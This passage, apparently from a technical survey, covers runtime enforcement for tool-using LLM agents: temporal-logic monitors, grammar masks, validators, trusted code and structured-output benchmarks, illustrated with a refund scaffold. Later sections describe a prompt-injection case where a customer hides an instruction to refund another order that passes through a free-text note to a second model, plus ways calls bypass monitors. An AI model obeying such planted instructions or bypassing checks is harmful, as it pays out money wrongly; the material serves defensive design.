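ContrAgent expresses each contract's assumption and guarantee in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "next" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. In one example, an agent may issue a refund only after an approval, and only up to 42 dollars. If the agent proposes a 50-dollar refund after the approval, the guarantee fails permanently, and ContrAgent blocks the call before the tool runs.

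The monitor keeps the part of the formula that the run still has to satisfy and simplifies it after every action. It doesn't reread the trace, so the time for each check doesn't grow with the length of the conversation. If the formula simplifies to "false", the call violates the contract. This test never raises a false alarm, but it can detect a contradiction later than a solver would. The agent may therefore take an action after which no continuation can satisfy the contract, just as an inexact mask can lead decoding into a dead end.

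The theory's limit on completion applies here too. If a contract requires a confirmation after each refund, the agent can send it at any point in the session. At the end, ContrAgent reminds the agent to send any missing confirmation, and records a failure if the agent still doesn't send it.

In the main live test, Gemini 2.5 Flash handled 40 tasks in each of seven customer-service domains, some permitted by the operating procedure and some forbidden:

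| Method | Permitted tasks completed (percent) | Forbidden tasks blocked (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91 | 32 |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64 | 94 |
| Second model judges each call | 24 | 98 |
| ContrAgent | 90 | 98 |

ContrAgent added a median of 0.135 seconds per task. With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45 percent of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 percent. In the healthcare domain, completion fell from 90 to 83 percent because the agent didn't try again after receiving the message about a blocked call, although it was allowed to.

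These results are much better than those of the τ-Bench study in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, where blocking left few tasks completed safely. ContrAgent, Soteria and Agent-C all return the reason for a rejected call to the model, which may explain part of the difference. But the tasks and rules also differ, and a single rule can greatly change a conformance score. When Xiao and colleagues scored recorded conversations from τ²-bench, 97 to 99 percent of Claude 3.7's successful runs broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn.

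ContrAgent's counters can hold running totals, so a contract could limit the sum of all refunds on A17. However, each session has its own counters, so the total starts at zero if the customer opens a second chat, and another refund of 4,000 cents would pass. To enforce the limit across chats, the monitor has to read the balance from the shop's database, and the payment tool still has to compare the refund with the balance and subtract it in one step.

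## The code that must be trusted

All the proofs about the shop's scaffold depend on code, not on the model. If `check` accepts a refund on somebody else's order, or the payment tool pays twice, Q′ fails even if the reasoning about the rest is correct. The trusted code consists of the components that a guarantee depends on but nobody has checked. Enforcement replaces trust in billions of parameters with trust in this code, which people can at least read and test.

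### From the schema to the payment

Suppose the shop sends its JSON schema to an engine, the model answers with a refund of 4,000 cents on A17, and the shop pays. Eight components play a part:

| Component | What has to be right | Does Q′ depend on it if the validator runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Schema translation | the grammar keeps every limit in the schema | no |
| Tokeniser tables | the text listed for each token is the text the token adds to the answer | no |
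| Mask engine | it blocks every token that leads outside the grammar | no |
| Serving software | it applies the right mask to the right request | no |
| JSON parser | it reads the text as all later code does | only if later code reads the text again |
| Validator | it accepts only refunds that the rules allow | yes |
| Order data | it has the right customer's orders and balances | yes |
| Payment tool | it pays the approved amount on the approved order, once | yes |

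The first four components help produce the answer, so a fault in one of them can at worst produce a bad answer, which the validator rejects. For example, the tokeniser table might list a token as `0` when it prints `00`. After `refund(B02, 1250`, the engine would count five digits where the answer has six, and `refund(B02, 125000)` would get past an otherwise exact mask. The validator would reject this answer, and the customer would go to the fallback H. If there were no validator, the bug would cost the shop 112,500 cents, and the proof would depend on the other seven components being correct.

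The parser can return a wrong value without violating Q′, provided the scaffold uses only the parsed value from then on. If the parser misreads 4,000 as 400, `check` tests the same 400 that the shop pays, so the customer gets too little but Q′ holds. Q′ may fail if the parser has a memory error, because a crafted text could then overwrite other parts of the program, including the validator.

### A missing pair of brackets

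The scaffold writes each customer's orders into the grammar before the model starts. This splicing step is itself trusted code if the proof relies on the mask, and it is easy to get wrong. In the grammar notation that engines use, joining two pieces binds more tightly than the vertical bar, just as multiplication binds more tightly than addition. Take a rule with a gap for the order:

```
refund  →  "refund(" ORDERS ", " amount ")"
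```

If the scaffold fills the gap with `"A17" | "B02"` and leaves out the brackets, the result is

```
refund  →  "refund(" "A17"   |   "B02" ", " amount ")"
```

The engine parses this as a choice between two complete answers. One is `refund(A17`, and the other is `B02, ` followed by any amount and a closing bracket. The rule now generates 1 + 99,999 = 100,000 strings, and none is among the 199,998 refunds the shop meant to allow. The shop's parser rejects every one, so the error blocks all refunds but doesn't endanger Q′.

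In other languages a fragment can be a valid command. Suppose a model writes database queries under this rule:

```
query  →  "DELETE FROM tickets WHERE order_id = " IDS " AND status = 'closed'"
```

Without brackets around the two order codes, the first alternative ends after `'A17'`. The model can then write `DELETE FROM tickets WHERE order_id = 'A17'`, which is valid SQL but also deletes open tickets.

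Names can cause a similar problem. If customers may choose labels for their orders, one could choose `A17" | "C99`. Putting quotation marks around this label turns it into two names, and the mask then allows C99, which may be somebody else's order. Zhang and colleagues therefore escape special characters so that the engine treats each name as literal text. They prove that with both escaping and brackets, the gap allows exactly the names in the list, and the text before and after it stays the same.

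### Testing an engine against its grammar

That proof concerns the meaning of the notation on paper. Zhang and colleagues use the XGrammar engine, whose own code for reading grammars may interpret them differently. Their theorem about declared names therefore explicitly assumes what they call engine-denotation correspondence, which means that the engine gives the grammar the same meaning it has in the proof and computes exactly the masks that follow from it.

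They examined this assumption by differential testing, running the engine and the mathematical definition on the same inputs and looking for disagreements. The tests covered 24 configurations, including names with quotation marks, backslashes and line breaks, and names 256 characters long. XGrammar accepted all 90 strings that the definition permits and rejected all 772 forbidden strings, among them undeclared names, near misses and the fragments that missing brackets would allow. Further tests recomputed the allowed tokens step by step.

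Such a small number of strings can be informative because the spliced parts use only two constructs, quoted text and bracketed alternatives. JSON Schema has many more constructs, which helps explain why XGrammar did so much worse in Geng and colleagues' tests. Those tests also covered the translation from schema to grammar, a step that Zhang and colleagues skip by writing the grammar themselves.

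The tests don't replace the assumption, and Zhang and colleagues still state their theorem as conditional on it. A new release of the engine could behave differently, so a programmer who relies on the mask should repeat the tests after every update. The shop could also run all 200,003 permitted answers through the engine to find any that it wrongly blocks, but there are far too many forbidden answers to test them all.

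### What a second check adds

A validator after the mask catches most engine errors, but the two checks can share errors. Suppose the mask lets a bad answer through once in a thousand outputs, and the validator accepts one bad answer in a thousand. A bad answer passes both once in a million outputs only if their errors are unrelated. If both checks are generated from one schema, and its maximum was mistyped as 999999 instead of 99999, both will accept the same wrong values every time.

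The shop's `check` avoids this error because it compares the amount with the order's value in the database, not the schema's maximum. But if the scaffold fetches the wrong customer's orders and uses that list for both the grammar and `check`, the model can refund a stranger's order and both checks will allow it. A second check therefore helps most when it has its own code and gets its data separately.

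### Defects in the software that runs models

The mask engine usually runs inside a larger program that loads the model, divides the hardware between requests and converts tokens to text. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 929 bugs from the public records of five such programs up to 1 December 2024. About 65 percent were crashes, which are the easiest failures for a scaffold to handle because no answer arrives and H takes over. In one case, the server of vLLM, a widely used program of this kind, crashed on requests for output in a given JSON format.

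Another 121 bugs led to wrong output from a running system. Of these, 102 concerned the generated text itself. In 37 cases the text was garbled, and in 17 it changed with the optimisation method or the environment, even with randomness switched off. Liu and colleagues attributed 12 of all 929 bugs to errors in splitting text into tokens and 39 to errors in handling parallel work.

One of the parallel errors occurred in llama.cpp, where several workers interfered with each other because a sampling method kept its state in a variable they shared. If a mask engine shared its parser state in the same way, one customer's answer could change which tokens were legal in another's. A test that sends one request at a time would not detect this.

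These figures count bug reports, not affected requests, so they don't measure how often a mask fails. The programs have also changed a great deal since 2024. But the figures show that a mask-only proof depends on more than a correct mask algorithm.

### Unverified complaints about hosted services

Outsiders can't inspect the code behind a hosted service, so much of the public evidence about its faults comes from customers' complaints. In *Structured model outputs (Responses API) returning invalid JSON 80% of the time*, Modrak (2026) wrote on OpenAI's developer forum in March that most answers lacked commas or brackets. The invalid text also appeared in OpenAI's logs, which makes an error in the developer's program less likely. The errors began after the developer added web search.

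Nobody has confirmed the report. One respondent suspected an endless run of white space, and another could not reproduce the fault but had seen similar complaints fairly regularly. Modrak's post included neither the schema nor a complete response. Its only error message, about a missing colon after a key, could also have come from a cut-off answer. An exact mask allows an answer to be cut off but not to lack a comma in the middle, so the complete response would have helped show which had happened.

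Other threads on OpenAI's forum were active in 2026 and are equally unverified. Their titles complain that:

- the service ignored a strict schema in background mode but followed it otherwise;
- the service began to reject schemas that it used to accept, without notice;
- the answer sometimes appeared twice in a row;
- the model GPT-6-Luna occasionally returned an additional message.

A scaffold can prepare for these faults whether or not the reports are accurate. The validator handles an ignored schema, and a rejected schema leads to H. Repeated answers are harder to handle. Suppose a response contains a refund of 2,000 cents on A17 twice instead of once. If the scaffold processes every message it finds, both refunds pass `check`, and the balance of 4,000 cents covers both. Q′ holds, but the customer gets twice the intended amount. The scaffold should therefore reject any response that doesn't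 contain exactly one answer.

### Two readings of the same number

A repeated `amount` key can make a validator approve 4,000 cents while the payment code reads 12,500. Large numbers cause the same kind of disagreement. JSON sets no limit on the size of a number, but JavaScript normally stores numbers in a 64-bit floating-point format that can represent every whole number exactly only up to 2^53, or 9,007,199,254,740,992.

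Suppose the shop replaces its order codes with long numbers, and the customer owns order 9007199254740993. A Python validator reads this number exactly and approves the refund, but a JavaScript payment service reads the same text as 9007199254740992 and refunds a different order. Neither library has a bug, because the JSON standard allows both behaviours, with only a warning that they may cause trouble.

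Inside one program, the shop avoids this by passing on the typed `Refund` and discarding the text. But if the payment service runs on another machine, the scaffold has to send text or bytes again. To remove any repeated keys, it should write a new message from the `Refund` instead of forwarding the model's answer. It should also send order numbers as strings so that no program rounds them.

Verified parsers are a stronger remedy for this kind of message. *EverParse*, by Ramananandro, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2019), takes a description of a message format and generates a parser and a serialiser, the code that writes messages. It also produces machine-checked proofs that the parser never reads outside the message's memory and that parsing a message recovers the value the serialiser wrote. If both machines use parsers proved correct for the same description, they can't read a message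 differently.

EverParse is designed for binary formats, such as those used in secure internet connections, so it doesn't directly help with JSON from a model, but the shop could use it between the scaffold and the payment service. Its proofs take the format description as given, so they can't reveal that one program uses cents and the other dollars.

### Routes around the check

A correct validator doesn't protect the shop from payments that bypass it, such as those made by the nightly job that reads old transcripts. The framework that connects an agent to its tools can also let payments through unchecked. Some frameworks let a monitor register a callback, a function that the framework runs before each tool call. The monitor rejects a call by raising an error, and Shivakumar and colleagues warn that the framework must propagate that error. If the framework only logs it and runs the tool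 anyway, the payment goes through despite the rejection.

Their own system, Agenra, has a related limit because the monitor's interface and the application share one Python process, and Agenra doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code within it. An agent that could run its own Python there might reach a tool directly. The simplest protection is to give the payment credentials only to the service that runs `check` and `reserve`, and to run that service in a separate process. Any other program that tried to pay would then fail to log in.

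A tool can also do things that its description leaves out. In one of Agenra's tests, a batch tool's declaration omitted some of its effects, so the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion.

### Bugs at the edge of a proof

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) gives direct evidence of where faults remain when programmers have proved part of a system correct. Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems that spread their work over several computers and came with machine-checked proofs. They read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, including some that crashed servers and others that returned wrong results to clients.

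Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the proved protocols. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly where proved code met unproved code, such as the operating system or the network. This is good evidence that the proofs worked for the parts they covered, and it suggests testing the interfaces with unproved code. The researchers built a tool to do this, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

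In the shop, the corresponding places are the code that fetches orders for `check` and the code that turns a `Refund` into a payment request. If the database stores values in dollars and the fetching code doesn't convert them to cents, A17 appears to be worth 40 cents, and `check` rejects nearly every valid refund on it. A single test with a real order would reveal this error, which no proof about `check` would catch.

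### Running the proved code itself

The program that runs can also differ from the one that was verified, because verifiers often prove a property of a simplified model of the code, and somebody then writes the real code by hand. Agenra decides on each call using the same Lean functions that the proofs are about. A compiled version of these functions runs during every task, so there is no handwritten copy of the core that could differ from what the researchers proved.

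This adds little delay. For workflows of three to five tool calls, the median time was between 1.27 and 3.04 milliseconds with the Lean core, depending on the application, and between 0.76 and 1.52 with a version written in Python. Setting up a task took about 22 milliseconds with the Lean core and 0.05 with the Python version. A single call to a language model usually takes much longer than any of these.

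Shivakumar and colleagues still list many things that they have to trust:

- Lean's compiler and runtime system.
- The Python code that translates the policy, exchanges JSON with the Lean core and runs the tools. It must run exactly the call that Lean approved, with the same arguments.
- Basic operations inside the core that the proofs treat as given, such as decoding data and testing labels.
- The tools, which must have only their declared effects, and the scanners and filters, which must do what they claim.
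- The application's declarations, for example which data are confidential and which directory supplies a recipient's address.
- The people who approve individual calls. Agenra checks that an approval exists and that nobody has used it before, but not whether approving the call was sensible.

A proved monitor can do harm if the directory it relies on is wrong. Suppose the policy allows sending one report to Alice at her address in the company directory. If an attacker changes that address, Agenra will correctly match the recipient with the directory and send the report to the attacker. The shop's validator depends on its order database in the same way.

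The researchers kept the Python version of the monitor and compared it with the other version by differential testing. For a change to a message quota, both versions agreed with separately written equations in 4,272 replays. This agreement is useful evidence about the parts that differ between the versions, but it can't show whether a tool's effects have been declared incorrectly, because both versions rely on the same declaration.

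### What a hosted service's customer can and cannot check

A customer of a hosted service can check every answer. The customer's scaffold can validate the text against the original schema, look at the stop reason and count the messages in the response. It can also send test requests that ask for forbidden values.

Such tests provide little evidence about rare failures. If 3,000 independent requests all return valid answers, the failure rate could still be one in a thousand, because a service with that rate would pass the test about 5 percent of the time (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). The result also applies only to prompts like those tested and to the engine the provider was running that day.

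The customer can't tell what ran behind the interface. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money unnoticed, such as running a smaller model, storing the weights less precisely, shortening the hidden instructions or returning a stored answer to a similar question. If the provider does this only occasionally, the visible text doesn't reveal it.

Song proposes that the provider attach a cryptographic proof to each response, which anyone could check without learning the model's weights or hidden instructions. The method checks a random sample of the model's computation, and with the default settings a provider could skip almost half the work and still pass. It checks the mask more strictly. It turns the customer's schema into a finite automaton with at most 128 states, and the proof must show that every generated token was legal in the automaton's current state. The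 method rejects schemas with keywords it doesn't support, including `uniqueItems`.

Producing one such proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics processor, and large commercial models are far bigger. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher, who tested only open models, so it doesn't show that a commercial provider could offer such proofs.

A proof that the provider applied the mask would add little for the shop, because an ordinary validator can test the answer directly in milliseconds. A proof of which model ran would give the shop new information, but Q′ doesn't depend on it. If the provider quietly switched to a weaker model, the shop would still never pay more than an order's value, but it might refund A17 when the customer meant B02. The shop couldn't detect the switch from the validator's result or the provider's response.

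## Valid answers that are wrong or harmful

Suppose the customer writes that the kettle in order A17 arrived broken and asks for a refund. The validator accepts 16,505 answers, but only two are reasonable: `refund(A17, 4000)` and `escalate(damaged)`. The other 16,503 include `refund(A17, 1)`, which pays the customer one cent, and `refund(B02, 12500)`, which refunds an order that arrived intact. Q allows all of them because it limits what the shop pays regardless of what happened to the kettle. The stored balances cap the shop's total loss on this customer at 16,500 cents, the value of both orders, but the outcome within that cap depends on the model.

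### How often valid answers contain wrong values

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured the gap between valid and correct answers. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a JSON schema, and compared each answer with a reference answer that people had written and checked. The texts came from 5,000 sets of Wikipedia passages, 209 scanned documents and 115 recorded meetings. The models received the scans and recordings as text, so the test didn't depend on how well they process images or audio.

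The pass rate is the percentage of answers that satisfy the schema. Value accuracy is the percentage of individual values in the reference answer that the model reproduced exactly, and an answer that violates the schema scores zero. The table gives both for six of the models, with the pass rate first.

| Model | Wikipedia | Scanned documents | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9 / 82.5 | 92.0 / 54.6 | 86.9 / 18.0 |
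| GLM-4.7 | 97.2 / 83.0 | 84.9 / 57.5 | 90.4 / 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.3 / 82.2 | 78.6 / 55.9 | 86.0 / 23.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.4 / 80.9 | 88.7 / 46.6 | 95.6 / 20.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 / 79.8 | 99.5 / 67.2 | 77.3 / 17.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 99.1 / 77.4 | 90.4 / 50.1 | 99.1 / 15.2 |

The highest share of values that any model got right was 83.0 percent on Wikipedia passages, 67.2 percent on scanned documents and 23.7 percent on meetings. On meetings, 99.1 percent of Nemotron's answers satisfied the schema, but only 15.2 percent of its values were right. In one meeting, the participants discussed a target market aged 15 to 35, and a model wrote "25 to 35". A validator can't catch this error without checking the answer against the transcript.

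The scoring is strict. "United States" counts as wrong if the reference answer is "American", and so does a correct list in a different order. But a second score, which gives partial credit for shared words, reached only 88.7 percent on Wikipedia passages and 46.4 percent on meetings. Most of the models ran with reasoning switched off, and newer models may do better. Singh and colleagues also have ties to the company behind Interfaze-Beta, which ranked sixth overall. *LLMStructBench* (2026), a benchmark built from real messages, also scores validity and accuracy separately.

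Singh and colleagues also tested whether schema enforcement by the provider improves the values. They tried it with three models on the meetings:

| Model | Pass rate, without / with enforcement | Value accuracy, without / with enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 95.6 | 23.7 / 27.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3 / 86.9 | 19.0 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9 / 80.8 | 18.0 / 17.3 |

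Since invalid answers score zero, dividing value accuracy by the pass rate gives the approximate accuracy of the valid answers alone. With enforcement, this accuracy rose only from 27.6 to 28.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and changed by less than one point for the other two models. The two Gemini models produced more valid answers, but a valid answer was about as likely to be wrong as before. GPT-5.4's pass rate fell, perhaps because more of its answers reached the 2,048-token limit.

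### How masking changes the model's choices

A mask can also shift probability from one valid answer to another, as it did when it turned refunds of 40,000 cents into refunds of 4,000. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the shift can be, using a model that writes five binary digits and always gives 0 and 1 equal probability. Without a mask, each of the 32 strings has probability 1/32. Now suppose a grammar allows only `00000` and the 16 strings that begin with 1.

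The model assigns equal probability to the 17 permitted strings, so each should have probability 1/17. But with a mask, both digits are legal at the first step, so the model writes 0 half the time. The mask then allows only more zeros, so `00000` appears with probability 1/2, and each of the other 16 strings appears with probability 1/32.

In general, let p(y) be the probability that the unmasked model writes the answer y. Let m₁, m₂ and so on be the total probability of the legal tokens at each step of y, and let Z be the total probability of all permitted answers. Then

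```
with a mask:                        p(y) / (m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ)
keeping the model's own preferences:   p(y) / Z
```

For `00000`, m₁ is 1 and the other four are 1/2, so the first formula gives 1/32 × 16 = 1/2. For a string that begins with 1, every m is 1, so its probability stays at 1/32. A mask therefore favours an answer if the model, having started it, would probably have gone on to produce an invalid string. Z is the same for every answer, so dividing by it preserves their relative probabilities.

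Retrying with the same prompt until an answer passes gives the second distribution. This takes 32/17 (about 1.9) tries on average in this example, but far more when valid answers are rare.

A mask can produce the same distribution if it multiplies the probability of each legal token by the probability that the unmasked model would go on to finish a permitted answer. After a 0, this factor is 1/16, because the model would have to write four more zeros. After a 1, the factor is 1. The two options then have weights of 1/32 and 1/2, which normalize to the correct probabilities of 1/17 and 16/17.

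### Two corrections from 2026

Computing this factor exactly would require summing the probabilities of all possible continuations. SHIM, the method of Özgü and colleagues, estimates it instead. For each grammar, they let the model write 1,000 answers without a mask and record which ones are valid. They then train a small statistical model to predict validity from the parser state, the lexer state and the next token. Training takes at most five minutes. During generation, SHIM reweights only tokens that the mask allows, so the soundness proof still holds.

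SHIM was tested with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers. Distortion was measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The table shows results averaged over the grammars. ASAp is an older method that learns from earlier attempts which beginnings lead to dead ends.

| Method | KL divergence | Seconds per answer |
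|---|---|---|
| Plain mask (SynCode) | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, up to 100 attempts | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, using only the next token | 0.129 | 2.45 |

The logistic regression version was faster than the plain mask, probably because better early choices lead to shorter answers. But it did worse than the plain mask on two of the 14 grammars and on one of four database queries, the only one that combined several tables.

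These measurements show how closely SHIM follows the model's preferences, not whether the answers are correct. If the model mixes up the two orders and prefers B02, even a perfect correction will preserve that mistake.

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) trains the model itself to work within the grammar. In the paper's introductory example, the model would continue with "great" or "huge", but the grammar allows neither. It picks "real" from the remaining words, and the mask then leads it to "real disaster" when the right answer was "major success".

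For each training input, the method generates three random valid answers and one from beam search, which keeps several partial answers and returns the most probable result. A frozen copy of the original model scores each answer on how probable it is given the input and how well the input can be reconstructed from it. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, without needing reference answers. The mask stays on during normal use.

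The second score is there because the first alone can favour generic answers that lose information. But neither score is reliable by itself. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned only from the reconstruction score, its result on finding names in text fell from 75.2 to 59.7. With both scores combined, the 8-billion-parameter model improved on all three tasks:

| Task | Mask | Mask with beam search | Mask after GrammarRL |
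|---|---|---|---|
| Translating English into sign-language labels | 61.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 |
| Classifying research abstracts | 47.8 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
| Finding names in text | 75.2 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

Each task has its own accuracy measure, on a scale of 0 to 100. The average gain over plain masking across three model sizes was 9.8 points. Beam search without training did better on names, but it takes about three times as much generation.

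Tuccio and colleagues note that a new grammar requires new training, and SHIM also needs fitting for each grammar. The shop writes a new order list into the grammar for every customer, so neither method works directly with its scaffold.

### Whether required formats damage reasoning

Researchers have also debated whether required formats make models worse at reasoning. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) tested models that are now old, comparing their answers in plain language with their answers in formats such as JSON. It found that strict formats can hurt reasoning but help with classification, where a short list of permitted answers prevents some errors. Most of the loss in reasoning disappeared when a model first answered in plain language and then converted its answer to the required format.

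*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) offered a theoretical explanation, which is the proof behind SEVerA's decision to leave reasoning unmasked. Suppose a model must decide whether a network of one-way streets has a route from one point to another, and the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", each a single token. The model then has to find the answer in one run, which passes through the same number of layers however many streets there are. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a circuit of fixed depth can compute the result of such a run, and theorists believe that these circuits can't solve the route problem for street networks of every size.

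If the model can write intermediate steps before its answer, it runs again for each token. For any given algorithm, there is a model that can carry it out this way. The grammar only has to allow some reasoning before the answer.

The proof covers every grammar that allows finitely many answers, including the refund grammar. But it concerns how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so it doesn't show that a model will fail on a short message about two orders. The same limit also applies to an unmasked model that answers immediately.

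The researchers' program, CRANE, lets the model write freely until it produces an opening marker, `<<`, and then applies the mask until the closing marker, `>>`. The table shows their results averaged over nine open models on GSM-Symbolic, the school math problems that SEVerA also used.

| Method | Correct formulas (percent) | Formulas that parse (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer, no mask | 27.0 | 86.0 |
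| Immediate answer, mask | 28.3 | 96.2 |
| Reasoning first, no mask | 31.6 | 88.9 |
| CRANE | 36.7 | 93.7 |

The mask didn't reduce accuracy when the model answered immediately. Accuracy rose when the model could reason first, and it was highest when reasoning came before a masked answer. But CRANE guarantees less than an ordinary mask, because the mask never starts if the model doesn't write the opening marker. A scaffold that uses this method must check for a complete marked answer and send everything else to the fallback H.

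Masks sometimes help more than this. In another test by Banerjee and colleagues, models translated text into logical formulas for a theorem prover, under a grammar that allowed reasoning in comments. Llama 3.1 8B got 32.0 percent right with unmasked reasoning, 39.4 percent with an ordinary mask, and 46.3 percent with CRANE. Only 57 percent of the formulas it wrote without a mask compiled.

### Separating the prompt from the mask

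A scaffold that asks for JSON usually requests the format in the prompt and enforces it with a mask. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested the effects of the request and the mask separately. They gave ten models competition mathematics, graduate science questions and logic puzzles, and asked for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The table shows average accuracy for free-form answers and the change in percentage points when a format was required, all with the models' built-in reasoning mode switched off.

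| Model | Free-form answer | Format requested | Requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

For the six open models, most of the loss came from the prompt's request for a format. The effect was statistically significant in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those it was already present without the mask. Better masks therefore can't recover most of the loss. Three of the four commercial models lost nothing when the prompt merely requested a format.

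GPT-5.4-nano's large loss under enforcement came from formats other than JSON. With an XML mask, its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59.4 points. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating, and the grammar accepts any text in that field. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training for structured output focused on JSON.

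They found two remedies. In the first, the model answers freely and a second call converts the answer to the required format. This significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations and worsened two, but used about twice as many tokens. In the second, the model uses its reasoning mode before it writes the formatted answer, which improved 43 combinations and worsened 11.

Formats also improved some results. On logic puzzles, one open model tended to start free-form answers by filling in a table before working through the clues. A JSON schema with a reasoning field made it reason first. The order of fields matters because if the decision comes first, the model can only use the reasoning field to justify it.

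*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) gives further evidence that the instructions matter more than the mask. On hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini got 60 percent right with free-form reasoning and 51 percent in the provider's JSON mode, a difference that could be due to chance. With a long schema in the prompt, it got 34 percent right. When the researchers forced it to call a function, it wrote no reasoning first, and the median length of its answers fell from 752 tokens to 328.

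The size of the loss varies widely. A Haiku model lost 36.2 points with JSON in *Capacity, Not Format*, while Haiku 4.5 lost nothing in tests by Lee and colleagues. They warn against applying their results to function calls, where a grammar can encode correctness as well as presentation. The refund answer is close to a function call, so the shop should test its own task. The evidence still favours letting the model reason first and masking only the final answer.

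### When the schema has no place for "unknown"

If a schema contains no true answer, an exact mask guarantees a false one. Suppose the shop has the model fill in a form before it decides on a refund, and the form has a required field:

```
"arrived_damaged": true or false
```

The customer wrote only "I want my money back for A17." Without the mask, the model might assign 80 percent probability to "unclear", 15 percent to `true` and 5 percent to `false`. The mask removes "unclear" and rescales the rest, so the model writes `true` with 75 percent probability. The scaffold then receives a definite answer about whether the item was damaged, although the customer never mentioned damage.

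A validator that rejects "unclear" and asks again can push the model into the same guess.

The shop can avoid this by making the field an `enum` of `yes`, `no` and `unknown`. Making the field optional would also let the model omit it when the information is missing, but OpenAI's service requires every field to be present, so a schema used there must include an explicit value for missing information. The code S must then respond to `unknown` by asking the customer or escalating, never by paying.

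The extra value lets the model express uncertainty but doesn't force it to. The shop can test whether the model uses it by sending messages that leave out the necessary facts and counting how often the answer is `unknown`. In the refund grammar, `escalate(other)` serves the same purpose. Without it, a message that the model couldn't interpret would lead to a refund, a misleading escalation or `close`.

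Output constraints can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, so developers should test its safety behaviour with the constraints in place.

### Free text inside a valid answer

Suppose the shop replaces the four escalation reasons with a note of up to 300 characters for its support staff. The grammar still guarantees a closing bracket and the right length, but the model could write

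```
escalate("Manager has already approved 12,500 cents for B02.")
```

even if no manager has approved anything. The answer is valid, and Q holds when the scaffold opens the ticket, because it pays nothing. But a member of staff who believes the note may then make the payment by hand.

If another model reads the note, the text can also act as an instruction. A customer might hide a sentence in the complaint instructing any assistant that reads it to refund B02. If the first model copies that sentence into the note, the second model may follow it. The schema and the validator don't detect this because both accept any string of the permitted length.

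For a proof about the second model's scaffold, the note is therefore as unrestricted as the original message, except for its length. The length limit is the only useful premise that the check on the first answer adds. If the second scaffold can make payments, it needs its own `check` and `reserve`, which will keep its payments within Q′ whatever the note contains.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, describe this as an open problem for multi-agent systems. Their design checks a plan against one human user's wishes but doesn't certify messages between agents. They point out that one agent can corrupt another's reasoning without sending any openly malicious instruction, for example by sending a series of true but selective facts.

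### Passing on only simple values

The shop can close this route by keeping the customer's text away from any model that can act. One model reads the message but has no tools. It may return only simple values, such as an order from the customer's list, one of four reasons, and `yes`, `no` or `unknown` for damage. A second model decides what to do based on these values and never sees the message.

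With two orders, four reasons and three values for damage, the first model has

```
2 × 4 × 3 = 24
```

possible messages. The programmer can read all 24 and check what the second model, or ordinary code in its place, does with each. By contrast, a note of 300 characters drawn from the 95 printable characters of basic English text has 95^300 possible values, a number with 594 digits. A hidden instruction can't pass through the 24 messages in words, even if an attacker completely controls the first model.

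The attacker can still choose which of the 24 messages the second model receives. If the customer falsely reports a broken kettle, or a hidden instruction makes the first model do so, the second model gets the valid values `A17`, `damaged` and `yes`. Simple types block instructions but don't prevent false claims, so the shop may still need a photograph or a returned parcel before it pays.

Each type must also allow only a small set of values, because a list of numbers with no length limit can spell out any text in character codes. A web address, a file name or a customer-chosen product label can also contain an instruction, even if it is labeled an identifier in the schema. The scaffold should therefore return entries from its own list, as it does with `A17` and `B02`, rather than strings copied from the message.

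This protection makes the system somewhat less useful. When a customer writes "only the lid is broken, please send me a new one", the second model receives the value `damaged` but not the detail that a new lid would be enough. The shop could add a value for missing parts, but it can't anticipate every request. For requests that no value covers, the scaffold can keep the original message and show it to a human, clearly marked as the customer's words, without passing it to the second model.

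### Putting a probability on what remains

The scaffold cannot ensure that the model interprets a complaint correctly. The shop can only measure how often it does and assume that the rate will be similar for future customers. Bensalem and colleagues argue that such statistical claims belong in the same framework as other contracts. In their version, if a component's assumptions hold, it meets its guarantees with at least a stated probability.

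Their best argument is that different facts become available at different times. In their example, a caregiver tells a care robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18. Before the robot starts, software can check that the plan matches the request and the rules. Software can detect only from later observations that room 15 is closed for a medical procedure, and it can prevent a collision only while the robot is moving. They conclude that a single check can't cover all three cases, and propose three layers, each with its own contract.

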